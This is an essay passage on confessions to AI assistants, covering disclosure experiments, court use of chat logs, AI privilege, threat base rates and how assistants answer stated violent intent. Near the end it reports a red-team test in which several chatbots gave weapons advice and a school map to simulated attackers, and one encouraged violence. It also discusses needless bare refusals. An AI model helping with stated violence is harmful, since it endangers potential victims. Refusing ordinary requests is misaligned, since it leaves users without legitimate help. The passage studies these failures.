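In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) asked 200 Carnegie Mellon University students 15 questions on a laptop, including whether they had ever driven when they were pretty sure they were over the alcohol limit. The questions were the same for everyone, but the page had one of three designs. One looked official and displayed the university's crest, another had the title "How BAD Are U???" in red with a cartoon devil, and the third was plain.

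Students who saw the page with the devil answered yes to 28 per cent of the questions on average, compared with 21 per cent on the plain page and 17 per cent on the official one. About 20 per cent of students on the devil page admitted to secretly watching someone undress, compared with 5 per cent on the official page. Students on the devil page also said they had worried less about privacy. Yet 30 other students who were shown the devil page and the official page rated the devil page as much less secure.

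John and colleagues report that students were 1.98 times as likely to admit things on the devil page as on the official one. That figure averages 15 ratios, so a rare act counts as much as a common one. The overall rate of admission was about 1.65 times as high on the devil page. In a later experiment with 769 people, the gap was smaller still, at 33 per cent against 29. It disappeared when people first did an exercise on spotting phishing (fraudulent emails that ask for passwords and card details).

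Everyone had read that Carnegie Mellon researchers were running the survey, so the real risk was much the same on every page, and the students on the devil page were not necessarily being reckless. In terms of the earlier formula, the devil seems to have lowered their estimate of the chance of consequences, but not the chance itself. The researchers could not check whether the extra admissions were true, but students who saw the devil were no more likely than the others to say they had been tempted to invent something.

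The wording of a question also affected what people admitted. In another experiment, John and colleagues asked 890 visitors to the New York Times website about tax fraud and other misconduct. Some answered yes or no to "Have you done this behavior?" Others rated how unethical the act was, using one scale if they had ever done it and a different scale if they had not, so their choice of scale revealed whether they had done it. Admissions of cheating on a tax return rose from 13 per cent with the direct question to 22 per cent with the scales, and admissions of a false insurance claim rose from 2.6 to 6.2 per cent. Most of these people had already given an email address. Something similar may happen when a user mentions a theft while asking an assistant for help with a letter, since the admission is only background to the request.

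### More control and more exposure

Giving people more control over their information can also lead them to expose more of it. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) invited 132 students to join a campus networking site that was supposedly about to open. The students could skip any of 40 questions about their lives. The researchers told one group that their answers would appear in an online profile, and the other that the site would publish only half the profiles, chosen at random.

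The second group faced half the risk of exposure but answered only 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 per cent in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues think that the lottery made students feel less in control. The students may also have disliked not knowing what would happen. That would fit *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), which attributes apparently inconsistent privacy behaviour to uncertainty about risk. These percentages don't show how often students admitted something, because a truthful "no" also counted as an answer.

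A second experiment tested the effect of letting university staff, a riskier audience, see the site as well as students. Adding staff led students to answer fewer intrusive questions when publication was uncertain, but made little difference when it was certain.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about acts such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Some students read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to give permission, so they could answer and still refuse publication. Yet everyone who had a single box for all ten answers ticked it. The share of answers that the researchers could publish was about 25 percentage points higher with that box than without one, and about 36 points higher with a separate box for each question. When the researchers also asked to publish gender,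 age and country of birth, every student agreed, though these details make a person much easier to identify.

Brandimarte and colleagues compare this to drivers taking more risks because they are wearing seat belts. People focus on whether to release information, which they control, and neglect what others may do with it afterwards. Assistants offer similar controls. A user who opts out of having his chats used for training may feel safer confiding in the assistant, but opting out does not stop the police from getting the chats with a warrant.

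### What chatbot users have in mind

Few researchers have watched chatbot users decide what to share. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, in a copy of ChatGPT. The documents contained names, addresses and other sensitive details, and the students did not know the study was about privacy. In the first session they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy.

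In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing details such as a name or a social security number. The panel highlighted these details and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones. Students then took more care, sometimes also protecting details by hand. This resembles the effect of the phishing exercise, but everyone used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. The students were also handling details the researchers had supplied, which are easier to be careless with than one's own secrets.

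Nezhad and colleagues also summarise earlier interviews in which ChatGPT users described weighing privacy against usefulness and convenience. Some accepted the risk, some removed sensitive details, and some avoided certain tasks. They also based their decisions on mistaken ideas about how a chatbot processes data. A user who confesses cannot easily protect himself by removing details, because the incriminating detail is often the one he wants help with. Changing his brother's name in the message also does little to protect him if the account is in his own name.

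### How a confession reaches a court

A typed confession may be stored both in the company's logs and on the user's phone, and police in the United States can seek it from either. The Fourth Amendment generally lets people refuse a search of their phone unless the police have a warrant. But when chats turn up in criminal cases, it is often because the user agreed to a search, according to Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post article (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), quotes him as saying that "most people consent" although they shouldn't.

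Police in Missouri suspected a student of damaging 17 parked cars. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he would be in if he had smashed several cars, and later whether there was any way "they could know it was me". He was evidently thinking about getting caught, but apparently not about whether his phone could be used as evidence. He pleaded guilty and got five years of probation.

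If the police go to the company instead, the legal document they need depends on the data they want. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), American authorities can get a user's name, email address or payment details with a subpoena, which is a formal demand for evidence. To read what the user typed, they need a search warrant or its equivalent. They can also ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, then another 90, while they obtain one. OpenAI may disclose data without any of these documents if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It promises to tell users before it hands over their data, except when the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

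The companies publish counts of these requests. The table gives the number that led to disclosure in brackets, where the company reports it.

| Company and period | Requests for what users typed | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
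| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 (0) |

Requests to OpenAI for what users typed rose elevenfold in eighteen months but were still rare. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed such content from 84 accounts. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use one prominent AI platform, presumably ChatGPT, every week. On that estimate, the disclosures affected roughly one user in ten million. The risk is surely higher for someone who has confessed to a crime, since the police do not choose accounts at random. The counts also leave out phone searches, national security requests, civil lawsuits and reports a company makes on its own initiative.

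### When the other side asks

A civil lawsuit can expose the chats of people who have committed no crime. Before trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other in a process called discovery. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager who sued four social media companies over his mental health. The defence lawyers put his chats with ChatGPT into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness.

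In another case, a tyre company in Michigan sued a salesman who had left for a rival. His lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show he had nothing to hide. The search turned up a conversation in which the salesman asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted, even under a court order. The judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" of intentionally withholding information and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

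A party can also send a subpoena to the company that runs the assistant. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas that come through certain California courts, but says it may object if the party has not first tried to get the chats from its opponent. Users' chats can be disclosed even in lawsuits that don't involve them. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*, a court in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations, most of them from users with no connection to the case, with identifying details removed.

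### Practical questions and confessions

Many of the chats that reach court contain no confession. In *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (CNN, May 2026), Levenson reported on a man charged with murdering two students in Florida. According to prosecutors, days before the students disappeared, he asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a human being in a black garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. After ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, he asked, "How would they find out".

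In these practical queries, the user seeks information and admits nothing, and a crime novelist could type the same words. The queries look incriminating because of the other evidence, in this case that officials found one of the students dead in a garbage bag. Prosecutors have used Google searches in much the same way for years. We can therefore learn little about candour from such queries, because someone who types one into a search engine is not confiding in it.

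Even a query that seems to refer to a real event can be ambiguous. A man accused of starting a fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. A frightened smoker might ask the same question, but prosecutors allege that he started the fire deliberately and was trying to create an innocent explanation. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer told Levenson that ChatGPT logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene".

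The student in Missouri came closer to confessing, though he wrote "what if". A man in Florida told ChatGPT for months that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, but he was not admitting a past crime. The teenager was talking about his life, and the salesman was asking about email. Counting all these cases as confessions would greatly exaggerate how often people admit past crimes to assistants.

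Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. This is weak evidence of how often courts or the police use chats, because neither the police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they obtain. In half a year, OpenAI alone disclosed what users of 84 accounts had typed, so there are probably many disclosures that never become news.

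The sample is even weaker evidence of how often people disclose wrongdoing. A confession enters it only if someone investigates or sues the user, finds the chat, considers it useful and cites it where a reporter can see it. Twelve cases could result from a thousand confessions a year or from ten million. The sample also favours chats that look bad, because prosecutors have no reason to quote harmless ones.

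### Why a chat is not like a talk with a lawyer

A privilege is a rule that lets people keep certain communications out of court, even when they are relevant. Courts create privileges reluctantly, because each one may hide the truth. *Against an AI Privilege*, by the law professor Ira Robbins, identifies four things that recognised privileges have in common: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of confidentiality, a protected purpose such as getting legal advice, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence.

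A client who tells his lawyer about a hit-and-run meets all four conditions. The lawyer could lose her licence for repeating it, and people would get worse legal advice if they had to hide the facts. Psychotherapists can also lose their licences, and the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for them partly because treatment depends on confidentiality. The privilege for clergy presumes a religious role. Doctors are a less simple case because, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, American health privacy law still allows medical information to be disclosed under a court order, so even a confidential conversation may not be privileged.

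An assistant has no licence, and its company can change the terms of service that promise privacy. Intimacy alone does not create a legal privilege either. Courts can order people to produce their diaries, though a judge may limit who sees them.

*United States v. Heppner* tested this in February 2026. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner argued that the documents were privileged because he had put information from his lawyers into Claude, prepared the reports in order to talk to his lawyers, and later shared them with his lawyers.

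Rakoff rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim. The exchanges also were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy stated that the company collected what users typed and might disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, though he called this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. Sharing the documents with his lawyers later did not make them privileged.

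Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it did not apply, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Heppner was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

For Rakoff, the written policy settled whether Heppner could expect confidentiality. The experiments with the devil and the tick-boxes suggest that such a policy may have little to do with what users believe while typing. Some other judges have been more sympathetic to users. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey of at least eight rulings, describes one court's view that sending information through a third party's system "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy". Several courts have protected the chats of people who represented themselves,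 and one blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for such chats. When the firm wrote, no appeal court had ruled on the question.

Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that Rakoff misread existing law. The attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers, if they are necessary for getting a lawyer's help. For example, a client who brings his own interpreter to a meeting does not lose the privilege. Roth and Wexler think that a client who uses a chatbot to organise facts for his lawyer should sometimes get the same protection, and that the work-product rules already cover material the parties prepare themselves. Vyas (2026), in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, proposes protection for people without lawyers.

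Even if they are right, someone who types that he hit a cyclist and drove on would probably gain nothing, because he is not preparing to see a lawyer and there may be no lawsuit coming. Roth and Wexler themselves say that questions about how to conceal a crime should remain available as evidence.

### The argument over an AI privilege

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it benefits when people speak openly to them, and that it should protect what people tell AI for the same reason. The historian Nils Gilman similarly told Levenson that people who use an assistant as they would a therapist or lawyer should get the same privileges.

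One argument for privileges is that they deprive courts of little evidence. If a guilty client would have kept silent without the privilege, the privilege hides nothing the court would otherwise have had. This argument seems not to apply to AI assistants, because people already confess to them without a privilege, and Robbins therefore regards the gain in candour as speculative. But some users may confess only because they underestimate the risk. If they learned of it from news reports and kept quiet, the police would lose the evidence anyway, and those users would lose the chance to ask for help. Robbins's objection is therefore strongest while many users remain mistaken about the risk.

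He also argues that a privilege would mainly shield AI companies from scrutiny. OpenAI has an interest in such a privilege because families of shooting victims have sued it over what ChatGPT told the attackers, and the logs are evidence of its replies. The International Center for Law & Economics expects any privilege to belong to the user, not the company. A user who sued OpenAI could then still submit his own chats as evidence, but a violent user could refuse to let his victims' families see his chats unless the law made an exception.

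The limits would be hard to draw. The privilege for lawyers covers a client's past crimes but not requests for help with new ones. A similar AI privilege would protect the driver who confesses to the hit-and-run but not a man who wants help finding his brother in order to hurt him. But one conversation may contain a confession, a plan for a new crime and an unrelated question, and a court would have to separate them. Companies might also put embarrassing business records through a chatbot to hide them from the other side in a lawsuit. And it would be odd to keep chats from a judge while the AI company could read them for training or advertising.

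Robbins would prefer laws that limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and what they do with them, and that let a judge supervise access when lives are at stake. Technology could go further by running the assistant on the user's own device, or in a sealed part of a server that the company cannot look into, so that the company has nothing readable to hand over. But saved memory and human safety reviews may require the company to have access, and neither remedy protects a copy that the user keeps. The police found the Missouri student's messages on his phone and Heppner's documents at his home, so they did not need to ask an AI company for either.

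## How often does a stated intention to harm mean real danger?

A stated intention to harm probably rarely means real danger, although nobody seems to have measured this for users of AI assistants. Most people have imagined killing somebody, and very few ever do it. But many attackers tell someone beforehand, so a company can't safely ignore such statements from its users.

Most people who say they intend to harm someone don't mean it, but the few who do can use the same words. Suppose a woman types "I'm going to kill my husband." She may be venting or joking because he forgot to collect the children again. She may be trying out a line for a thriller. She may be panicking about an intrusive thought, an unwanted thought that horrifies her, because she fears she will act on it. She may want help to leave a husband who has beaten her for years, before she ends up killing him. Or she may mean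 it and have already bought poison. Her next message might show which is true, but if she only wanted to vent, she may not send one.

### Who imagines killing someone?

*Sharing Violent Thoughts on the Internet* (Abukamil and Piel, 2019) summarises the best-known survey of homicidal fantasies. In 1993 Kenrick and Sheets reported that 68 per cent of the undergraduates they asked had experienced at least one. Thirty per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women said they had them frequently. Most fantasies lasted a few minutes, but 18 per cent of the men reported some that lasted a few hours.

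Later figures vary with the question asked. In *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, Crabb used similar methods and found that 47 per cent of students had had a recent homicidal fantasy. Most of these fantasies followed a frustrating or threatening encounter with somebody. The psychologist David Buss reported that 91 per cent of men and 84 per cent of women had had a vivid homicidal fantasy at some point, according to the Dayton Daily News. His research covered 5,000 people, and the 375 murderers among them (University of Texas at Austin, 2005) were too few to explain such high percentages.

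Violent thoughts are also more common among the young. In *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025) followed children in Zurich and found that such thoughts became less frequent between the ages of 17 and 20. A detector of violent thoughts would therefore probably flag a disproportionate number of teenagers.

Many people who think about killing someone never plan to do it. In *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 5,726 Chinese pupils about the previous six months. Out of every 1,000, about 99 said they had thought about murdering someone, 28 had made a plan, 13 had prepared and 6 had attempted it. The figure for attempts is hard to believe, because it equals 600 per 100,000 in half a year, whereas Su and colleagues give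 the yearly homicide rate among young Americans as 11.7 per 100,000. Many of the pupils who reported an attempt may have meant something milder, or ticked the wrong box.

Violent thoughts are some evidence of danger. Eisner and colleagues cite research in which people who rehearsed violent scenes in their minds were more likely to behave violently, and clinicians ask about such thoughts when they assess risk. Iowa State University reports that convicted offenders who thought about killing were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes. But offenders are an unusual group, and most users of an assistant are more like the undergraduates.

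### What attackers reveal beforehand

Threat assessment specialists judge whether a particular person is likely to attack a particular target. They call it "leakage" when someone tells a third party about an intention to harm another person. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, count diaries and blogs as leakage, as well as remarks to friends, so a message to an AI assistant would presumably qualify.

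Most of the studies reviewed found leakage, meaning that attackers had revealed their intentions to other people beforehand. The US Secret Service examined 37 school attacks, and in 81 per cent of them at least one other person had known what the attacker was thinking about or planning. In another study, 67 per cent of 30 adult mass murderers had leaked their intentions. Attackers warned their targets much less often. Among 43 people who attacked or assassinated American public figures, none had threatened the target directly.

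These studies all started with people who had carried out attacks and looked back at what those people had said, without comparing them to people who said similar things and did nothing. A company sees the statement first and doesn't know whether an attack will follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people attack a school and eight of them told somebody beforehand, while 10,000 others made similar remarks and never hurt anyone. Then 80 per cent of the attackers told somebody, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who made such remarks went on to attack.

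Meloy and O'Toole describe the case of Charles Whitman, a University of Texas student who told a psychiatrist in 1966 that he fantasized about "going up on the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people". The psychiatrist did nothing, and five months later Whitman killed 14 people from the tower. The psychiatrist later said that other students often made similar remarks, and the surveys suggest he was right. But Whitman had also named a place and a weapon, and said he had beaten his wife twice.

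Passing the information on does not always prevent harm either. In Finland, Matti Saari told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking. In September 2008 the police interviewed him about videos of himself at a shooting range. He had a licence for his gun and had broken no law, so they let him keep it. The next day he killed ten people at his school.

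### Which signs matter most?

Meloy and O'Toole list leakage as one of eight warning behaviours. The others are preparing for an attack, fixation on a person or cause, identifying with soldiers or earlier attackers, a new kind of violence, a burst of activity related to the target, growing desperation, and a direct threat to the target or the police. They consider the direct threat arguably the least important in the attacks they studied, except when the target is close to the person making it, so a threat against a wife is more predictive than one against a senator.

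Testing these signs requires comparing people who carried out their threats with people who did not. For *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (2026), Almond, Zamany and colleagues recruited 257 adults online who said they had threatened someone with violence. Preparation, new violence and a burst of activity were the best predictors of physical violence, and each was associated with roughly triple the odds. However, participants who had not become violent also reported a fair number of warning signs, and all the evidence was self-reported.

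The effect of tripling the odds depends on where they start. Suppose ten in every 100 people who make a threat carry it out. Those odds are 10 to 90, so one sign raises them to 30 to 90, a 25 per cent chance. If the effects multiply, as the researchers' statistical model assumes, all three signs together raise the odds 27-fold and the chance to 75 per cent. If only one in 10,000 people who type a threat to an assistant would carry it out, the same three signs raise the chance to about one in 370. Both starting rates are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for assistants.

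A threat that includes details such as a name, a weapon or a date seems more alarming than a vague one. Meloy and O'Toole think that such details probably affect how well leakage predicts an attack, but the studies they review did not test this. Half of the mass murderers who leaked had been specific about the place, the victims or the time. The others had been at least partly vague, with remarks such as "I'm going hunting."

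Repetition is ambiguous too. Sirhan Sirhan wrote "RFK must die" in his diary for months before he shot Robert Kennedy. But *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation of the long (12 items)* distinguishes violent thoughts, which can be intrusive or recurrent, from threats and plans. A mother who types every night that she keeps picturing herself drowning her baby may be repeating herself because the picture appals her.

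A person who names a target and appears to research the crime may still be fantasizing. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, wrote to strangers online about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew, including his wife. According to Abukamil and Piel, the prosecution presented evidence that he had looked up women's addresses and searched the web for how to make chloroform. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and an appeal court agreed. Valle had bought no rope or chloroform and had never tried to meet the men he was chatting with. He had also falsely boasted of owning a cabin full of torture devices.

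The courts had to decide whether prosecutors had proved a crime, but a company or a wife might reasonably worry on much less evidence. In another case, about a man who posted violent lyrics about his wife on Facebook, the Supreme Court held that the content of the messages was not enough for a conviction and that judges also had to consider the writer's state of mind. Judges have witnesses and months of argument to help them do this, while someone reading a flagged chat may have only the words.

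### When almost everyone is harmless

No AI company appears to have published how often its users state an intention to harm someone, or how many of those users later do it. The counts of police requests cover only users the police asked about, so they don't provide either number. The figures in this calculation are therefore invented.

Suppose an assistant has 900 million users, and one in a million is dangerous, meaning that within a year he will type about an attack and then carry it out. That makes 900 dangerous people. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

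- true alarms: 900 × 0.9 = 810
- false alarms: 899,999,100 × 0.001 = about 900,000

The detector wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless users, yet a flagged user has about a one in 1,100 chance of being dangerous. Even if the detector caught all 900 dangerous users, that chance would barely rise. For half the alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one in a million harmless users.

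Companies can have people read the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. Suppose a cautious team reports anyone who might be serious, and so reports 90 per cent of the dangerous users and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A stricter team that required clear signs of preparation would report 60 per cent of the dangerous users and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Who decides | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Dangerous users missed | Chance that a reported user is dangerous |
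|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 810 | about 900,000 | 90 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Detector and cautious team | 729 | about 9,000 | 171 | 1 in 13 |
| Detector and strict team | 486 | about 900 | 414 | 1 in 3 |

The strict team spares about 8,100 harmless people a police visit but misses 243 attackers whom the cautious team would have reported. Choosing between the two approaches means deciding how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to prevent one attack, which depends on what the police do when they arrive.

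Either team has to read about 900,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, that takes 150,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time. Strangers also read the private messages of 900,000 harmless people, some of whom were asking for help. The delay matters too if an attack is planned for the next morning.

The table is based on the assumption that reviewers can recognise at least 99 per cent of false alarms, which is probably too optimistic. A deadpan joke that the detector wrongly flagged may also fool the reviewers, since they are reading the same words. They do better if they can see something the detector did not use, such as the rest of the conversation.

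The result also depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. A rate of one dangerous user in a million might be right for mass shootings, but it is surely far too low for domestic violence. If one user in 1,000 were dangerous, the same detector would produce 810,000 true alarms and about 899,000 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. But no detector could find 90 per cent of the people who hit their partners, because many of them never write about it.

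### A rifle in San Francisco

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Brinsa (2026) recounts the case in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, drawing on the San Francisco Standard's reporting. Anthropic banned the account and notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. When the newspaper published its story on 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

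Someone reading the log could see that he named a target and claimed to have the means. They could also see when he wrote this, and perhaps whether he had written anything similar before. A later question about when Amodei arrived at work would have looked like preparation, but none of the published accounts mentions one.

No one could tell from the log whether the rifle existed, whether he was smiling as he typed, or whether a friend was reading over his shoulder. His later explanation doesn't show whether he meant it, because a man who had meant it would have every reason to say the same. The lack of an arrest is slightly better evidence that he was harmless, but the police may have had too little information to act.

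The police had even less information than Anthropic's reviewers. The company refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy, according to the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw. The man had reportedly written that he had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. He may have written both, but the police had only the company's summary and could not check whether it was fair.

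The company was also judging a threat against its own staff, and fear can make an ambiguous message look clearer than it is. But it had reason to take such threats seriously. Days after the man's messages, according to Brinsa, security guards stopped somebody in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

Facts from outside the chat log would have helped most, especially whether the user had bought a gun. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that police found no dangerous materials after Anthropic reported a man in South Korea for threatening its headquarters. According to Mother Jones (2026), police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. But they had to judge that behaviour without knowing about the attacker's chats, because OpenAI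 had banned the account without telling them.

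## How should an assistant answer someone who discloses wrongdoing?

An assistant should usually hear the person out without contempt, refuse to help them harm anyone or hide ongoing harm, and help them stop or put things right. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules broadly agree with this, but assistants have not always behaved this way. The reply matters even if the company later calls the police. Anthropic took days to report the man who said he had a rifle, but Claude had to answer him within seconds.

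### How to whittle a knife

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks. If the user asks how to whittle one "so that I can kill my sister", Claude should withhold the instructions but can talk about the wish to kill her. The instructions would be the same in both cases, but in the second Claude would knowingly be helping someone who says he is planning a murder.

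OpenAI (2025) applies the same principle in its Model Spec, the corresponding document for ChatGPT. The assistant should tell a user the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 metre, which is school geometry, unless he says he wants to build the bomb and needs to buy enough explosive. OpenAI reasons that helping him would implicitly endorse the crime. The assistant also violates the Model Spec if it declines to help with the bomb but then gives the volume in case the user was only curious about spheres.

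The refusals OpenAI recommends have become less curt. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft of the rules in 2024, gave "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to someone who wanted tips for getting away with shoplifting. The 2025 edition still requires a refusal when someone states an illegal purpose, but the assistant may also explain the likely consequences or suggest alternatives, without shaming the user for asking.

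In one of OpenAI's examples, a user types "I want to shoot someone" and asks for nothing. The approved reply suggests talking to someone they trust or seeking professional support if the user is angry or overwhelmed. OpenAI treats a bare refusal as a minor fault, since there was no request to refuse. Anthropic similarly warns Claude against lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance, and against assuming that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

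When a user's purpose is unclear, OpenAI tells its models to assume the best and not to ask about the purpose just to decide whether to help. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are curious or careful, and the answer may prevent an accident. But Claude should refuse some requests even if only one person in a million would use the answer to hurt others.

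This exercise also shows why an assistant can refuse on much weaker evidence than a company needs to call the police. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to whittle a knife to kill their sister, and 990 of them are joking. If Claude refuses them all, the 990 go without whittling instructions, which harms them far less than the police visits they might get if Anthropic reported everyone.

The obvious weakness of these rules is that they depend on what people choose to say. A man who doesn't mention his sister gets the instructions, and the Zurich coin-tossing experiment suggests that people lie more readily to a machine. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, acknowledges that teaching a model either to comply or to refuse works badly when users obscure their intent, and proposes focusing on whether the answer itself is safe. This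 makes sense for a question about biology or hacking, where an assistant can explain the general idea and leave out the dangerous details. It helps less with whittling, where there are no dangerous details to leave out and the stated purpose is the only reason to refuse.

### After "only joking"

Anthropic allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user changes the subject or says he was joking. Saying so later does little to prove that he was, as in the case of the man who mentioned a rifle.

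Claude can stay wary without refusing everything. If the man next asks for a soup recipe, Claude can give him one. If he asks how to find out what time someone leaves work, Claude should probably decline, although it might have helped anyone else.

OpenAI is extending this caution beyond a single conversation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises changes the company announced on 30 October and gives the number of cases it had referred to the police. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information the user could misuse. It could then still take what the user said about the sister into account in a new chat. As with the saved threat against the brother, the drawback is that the warning may remain after the user has calmed down.

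ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. People can still ask how an attack affected the victims and how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions look harmless.

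The restriction on past attacks avoids the problem of hidden intentions because it does not depend on what the user says. Historians and worried parents lose some detail, but they could find most of it elsewhere. The power to end chats carries a greater risk of mistakes. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

The mother who keeps picturing herself drowning her baby could easily look fixated on violence, although the image horrifies her. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to quit a conversation about a user's mental health. The two rules conflict here because her messages are about both violence and her mental health. Ending the chat would be a serious mistake, since it might seem to confirm her fear that she is dangerous.

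### Ten chatbots and a pretend attacker

Written rules do not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec and found that GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The test covers the whole document, including personality and tone, so it does not show how often the models mishandle a confession.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test published in March 2026. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as users interested in attacking people. They gave ten popular chatbots scenarios based on real attacks in the United States and the European Union, such as school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. The prompts contained clues to the user's state of mind, including racist remarks and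 slang from misogynist forums.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Claude was also the only one that consistently discouraged violence, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

Some chatbots seem to have noticed the clues and helped anyway. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles. This worried tone protects nobody and may even make the assistant seem more responsible than it is.

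The percentages are hard to interpret because they count helpful responses without measuring how much each one would help an attacker. ChatGPT gave a map of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence, which was clearly wrong in context, but the user could probably have found a map elsewhere. Advice on choosing a weapon may help an attacker more.

Every user in the test was also pretending to be dangerous, so a chatbot that refused to discuss rifles or schools with anyone would have got a perfect score, despite being useless to hunters and parents. A better test would ask each question twice, with and without the clues, as in Anthropic's whittling example. A good assistant would answer when the clues are absent and refuse when they are present. The developers have since replaced the models in the test, so the ranking is out of date. The test is still good evidence that several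 companies released assistants that missed or ignored strong hints of violence.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued that the requests should have led to "an immediate and total refusal". He is right that the assistants should not have given advice on weapons. But both companies' rules allow an assistant to withhold that advice and still try to talk the person out of violence, which it could not do if a total refusal means saying nothing else.

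### Agreeing too readily

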